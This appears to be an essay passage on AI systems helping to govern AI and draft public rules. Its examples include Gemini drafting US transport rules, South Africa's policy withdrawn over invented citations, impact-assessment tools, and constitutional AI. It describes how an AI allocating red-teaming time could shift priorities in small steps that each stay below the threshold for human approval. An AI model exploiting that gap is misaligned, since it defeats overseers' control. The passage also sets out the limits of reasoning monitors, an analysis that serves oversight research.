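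Another of Caputo's examples is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. There are never enough testers, and he thinks an AI system might be better than people at deciding what they should test. He would require it to explain its allocation and would have people approve huge shifts. But small shifts can add up. If biology began with 30 percent of the testers' time and lost two percentage points every month, it would be down to 6 percent after a year, and no single shift would have been large enough to need approval.

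### Questioning and dismissing an official

The comparison with agencies fails where it depends on officials being people. A committee can summon the head of an agency, ask her under oath who pressed for a change, and call for her dismissal, and she knows this when she signs the rule. As Schmitz and Bryson argued, penalties don't influence an AI system in this way. Caputo's process therefore needs a named person to be responsible for the final rule, or it runs into the responsibility gap.

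Agencies also don't build the courts that review them, whereas one language model could draft a rule, summarise the public's objections, write the replies and check the final text. Each of Caputo's steps would then appear in the record, but a blind spot in the model could affect all of them.

In one respect, though, AI systems are easier to supervise than officials, because a tester can make them decide the same case repeatedly. The tester could give a system the same evidence a hundred times and mention in half the runs that the company wants to release its product before a rival does. If the average cut-off were 45 without that sentence and 58 with it, the pressure to release first would have influenced the proposal, whatever reasons the system listed. This would be a better check for true reasons than courts have for agencies, but it would only detect influences that someone thinks to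 test.

Caputo thinks that research into models' internal workings, and monitoring of the reasoning they write down, could one day give people a fuller guarantee than they get from human agencies. Monitoring written reasoning is not yet reliable. *MoReBench* found at most a weak link between the quality of models' written reasoning and the quality of their answers.

### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

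In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of how AI could write regulations. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained department records and interviewed six staffers, the presenter said a version of Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He typed in keywords for a topic, and it produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One staffer recalled that the document lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

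At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days.

The claim that the department has since used AI to draft a rule rests on one anonymous source, but the department has confirmed that AI helps it assess public comments. The source, a staffer, told ProPublica that AI had drafted an aviation rule, which was still unpublished, and the department did not comment. In July 2026 its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said publicly that AI was making rulemaking "faster, more effective". Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026) reports that he was describing its use to digest the tens of thousands of comments that complicated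 rules attract.

Officials still decide whether to issue a rule. The department's lawyers and rule writers, or the White House office that reviews regulations, could reject a bad draft, and a court could strike down the final rule. But these checks take people and time. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. If drafting takes 20 minutes and checking still takes a week, a department that wants more rules with fewer lawyers will be tempted to shorten the checking.

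The department also regulates driverless cars, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the driverless taxi company Waymo. ProPublica doesn't report that Gemini has drafted rules for such cars. If Gemini did, it would help write the rules for another AI system in which its maker had a stake. The conflict of interest would be much like that of an agency that has grown too close to the industry it regulates.

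The confirmed use also deserves scrutiny because it affects the public's part in rulemaking. Agencies have sorted comments with software for years. Before that, Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), contractors photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by category. A language model can do this faster and perhaps more consistently. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fears that officials could also tell it to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He notes that in 2025 government staff asked ChatGPT to judge in under 120 characters whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes they wanted to cut. Walter offers no evidence that anyone has filtered comments this way, but the public would find it hard to tell if someone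 had.

Federal agencies must consider and respond to public comments and may not completely prejudge the outcome, according to the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Suppose a truck driver objects that a proposed rule would make him park on a motorway. One model files his comment under "parking concerns", and another writes a paragraph thanking the public for those concerns. He has received a response, but perhaps nobody has considered his objection. A deregulation tool called SweetREX could come close to doing every step of rulemaking itself. The advocacy group Public Citizen describes a reported plan in which the tool could propose which rules to abolish, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with the agency deciding whether a human must approve.

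Judges would have trouble reviewing a rule drafted with AI. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told a panel covered by GovExec that a court has to see a rational link between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. Drafting with AI can save an agency time, but if nobody knows how the system got from the evidence to the decision, the agency may lose the rule in court.

Disclosure would make review easier. Governing for Impact, the lawyer Jordan Ascher's organisation, asked one federal agency whether it had used AI in a proposed rule and, if so, which product and prompts it had used and how staff had checked and used the outputs. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher admits that current law may not require agencies to disclose every use, but an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that argues for disclosure. A critic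 who had the prompts could also rerun the task to see how much their wording had affected the draft.

### South Africa's AI policy

The South African government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. It would have created several watchdogs, including a commission, and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). News24 then discovered that some of the academic journals in the draft's references didn't exist. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* cites a civil rights group, which found that at least six of the 67 sources were invented.

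The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft later that month. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as calling AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". That doesn't show that a language model wrote the policy itself. Someone may have written every proposal without AI and then asked a chatbot for references, or the chatbot may have suggested the watchdogs too.

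Many people could have rejected the draft before the public saw it. Officials checked it, the minister put his name to it, and the Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April, as Nozulela (2026) reports. Journalists found the fault only after the draft was published for public comment, with a deadline of 10 June. The official reviews had failed, but public scrutiny worked much as Caputo would hope. The government formally cancelled the draft in June, which leaves the country without such a policy for now. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the department had suspended two officials as a precaution and aimed to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027.

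Similar errors have turned up elsewhere. According to iAfrica, researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency were incorrect, and the agency admitted that AI had produced false sources. Deloitte, a consulting firm, had to correct a report for the Australian government for the same reason. In all these cases, someone could look up a reference and find that it didn't exist. If a chatbot had instead steered South Africa towards an insurance fund and away from strict duties on AI companies, the references could all have been real, and nobody would have had such a simple way to notice.

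### Listing the harms in advance

Before people write rules for a technology, they have to work out what might go wrong with it. AI companies and public bodies often do this in an impact assessment, a document that lists a system's likely benefits, its risks and ways to reduce them. Language models can produce such lists in seconds, and several research groups have tested how good the lists are.

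Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, started from 91,930 news articles about AI, of which 17,590 mentioned negative effects. They used a language model to turn these articles into neutral descriptions of a technology, paired with the harms the journalists had reported. They then gave such descriptions to GPT-4 and other models, asked each for one negative impact, and rated the answers for coherence, detail, relevance and plausibility.

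Mistral-7B, a small model trained further on the news examples, did about as well as GPT-4. But GPT-4 and the other model built to follow instructions left out whole categories of harm that the specially trained models included. A user who asked a general chatbot for a list of harms could find every item sensible and not notice that a category was missing. The comparison is limited because it counts only harms that journalists had written about, and ten countries supplied 84 percent of the articles. The models were also early. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that later models cover more, but those results concern moral dilemmas, not harms from new technology.

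Other tools do more of the assessment. The system in *ExploreGen* (2024) lists possible uses of a technology and classifies each by risk. In a test on facial recognition, AI developers were unfamiliar with many of the uses it listed, and both they and compliance experts found it helpful for brainstorming. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that retrieves risks recorded for similar models and compiles them into a report. In the final study, 58 percent of developers and 70 percent of media professionals preferred its reports. The researchers could not recruit enough experts to check the accuracy of the risks on a large scale, and they warn that the reports may omit harms to society as a whole. People can prefer a report because it is detailed and clear, even if it leaves out the worst risk.

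In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams instead of individuals and compared people who had AI help with people who had none. In ten workshops, 54 people assessed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Some teams used a Futures Wheel. They put the technology in the middle of a sheet, agreed on its direct effects, then added what each effect would lead to, continuing to a third ring. Others filled in what a particular person affected by the technology would see, hear, think and feel. Teams in the control condition started with a blank canvas.

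When teams assessed the chatbot companion, AI help improved both the quality of the assessment and their experience of the work, but it did little to improve quality when they assessed kidney allocation. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be limited where a task needs deep expertise. The difference could also be partly chance, since the 54 participants were divided among several methods and two technologies. If it is real, a council that hopes to use AI because it lacks experts may get little help on the tasks that need deep expertise.

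The teams used AI less when first coming up with ideas and more when grouping risks and looking for remedies. They preferred to ask AI for help rather than have it interrupt them. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI give hints instead of finished answers at the start, and that it mostly take over tedious parts of the process. This leaves most of the framing to people and makes it less likely that every team will begin from the same machine-written list.

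The method in *SEED-SET* (2026) tests the ethics of autonomous systems by combining measurements with the preferences of those affected, using language models in place of human judges. It takes the ethical criteria as given, and the study involved no human subjects. The method may help engineers narrow down a large number of designs, but the people who would have to live with the system had no opportunity to object if the models misjudged their preferences.

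In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a language model scores how other models treat people in simulated conversations. It scored 48,540 conversations, more than any team of experts could read. Ten leading models promoted behaviour that experts wanted in 68.7 percent of evaluations, but avoided the harms being tested in only 53.1 percent. The researchers audited the scoring model's reliability and had human experts review its work, so people could overrule it, at least in the cases they saw.

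Such checks matter most when an assessment has consequences. In *Evaluating Digital Inclusiveness of Digital Agri-Food Tools Using Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how inclusive farming technologies are. They followed the scoring scheme closely but differed from human experts when the context was slightly unclear. The researchers want institutions to decide how people can review and contest the scores before using them to award funding. Otherwise, a farmer whose project lost its grant because of a score would have nobody to complain to.

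### Models and the companies that make them

AI companies have the most direct reason to involve their models in governing AI, since they write the rules for those models. Anthropic has trained Claude with a method called constitutional AI, in which the company writes principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare possible answers. Those comparisons then help to train the model. Even if people draft every principle, a model does much of the assessing, and people read only a small part of its assessments.

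*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for training an AI model. Participants used Pol.is to suggest principles and vote on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates, selected statements that had wide support across groups, and reworded them for training. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

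The participants did most of the drafting, but the researchers decided which principles went into the final list. Participants could vote against each other's suggestions, but they had no vote on the final list or on whether Anthropic would use it in a product. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from this work, so the public had some influence on Claude, though the company decided how much.

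Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's 2026 constitution and asked Claude models to comment on drafts. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the document is weak evidence that the document is right, because Claude is trained on it. Objections could be more useful, because if a model keeps objecting to a passage it was trained to accept, either the passage or the model has a fault worth looking for.

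The constitution also addresses the danger that a flaw in a model's values will spread. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. This is sensible, but Anthropic has to instil that priority through the same imperfect training, so people still have to check whether it worked. Although Anthropic could have rejected anything Claude proposed, nobody outside the company had the power to reject the constitution.

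Anthropic has also used its models to measure how much of its research AI has taken over. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The models only assessed the work, but people inside and outside the company may rely on the result when deciding whether to slow AI development.

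If the same model rated both months by the same standard, a tendency to wrongly credit Claude with people's work could explain very little of the rise, because the model credited Claude with almost none in February. But the ratings might still be wrong if the rater or the standard changed, or if people and Claude now share tasks in ways that make it harder to say who leads. A rater that systematically gave Claude too little credit would be more worrying, because people would think they had more control than they do. People could check for both errors by rating a random sample of the work themselves before seeing the model's ratings.

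OpenAI set a firmer limit that month. In *Research acceleration* it announced an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that "people still set our research priorities". This too is the company's own account. It describes roughly the division that Moor wanted, in which people keep control of the goals, and it has the same weakness. Researchers choose priorities partly by looking at which experiments worked. If an AI system ran the experiments, summarised the results and ranked the most promising next steps, people could make every final choice and still rarely depart from its ranking. OpenAI could give outsiders a better idea of who sets the priorities by publishing how often its researchers had rejected a system's recommendations, and why.
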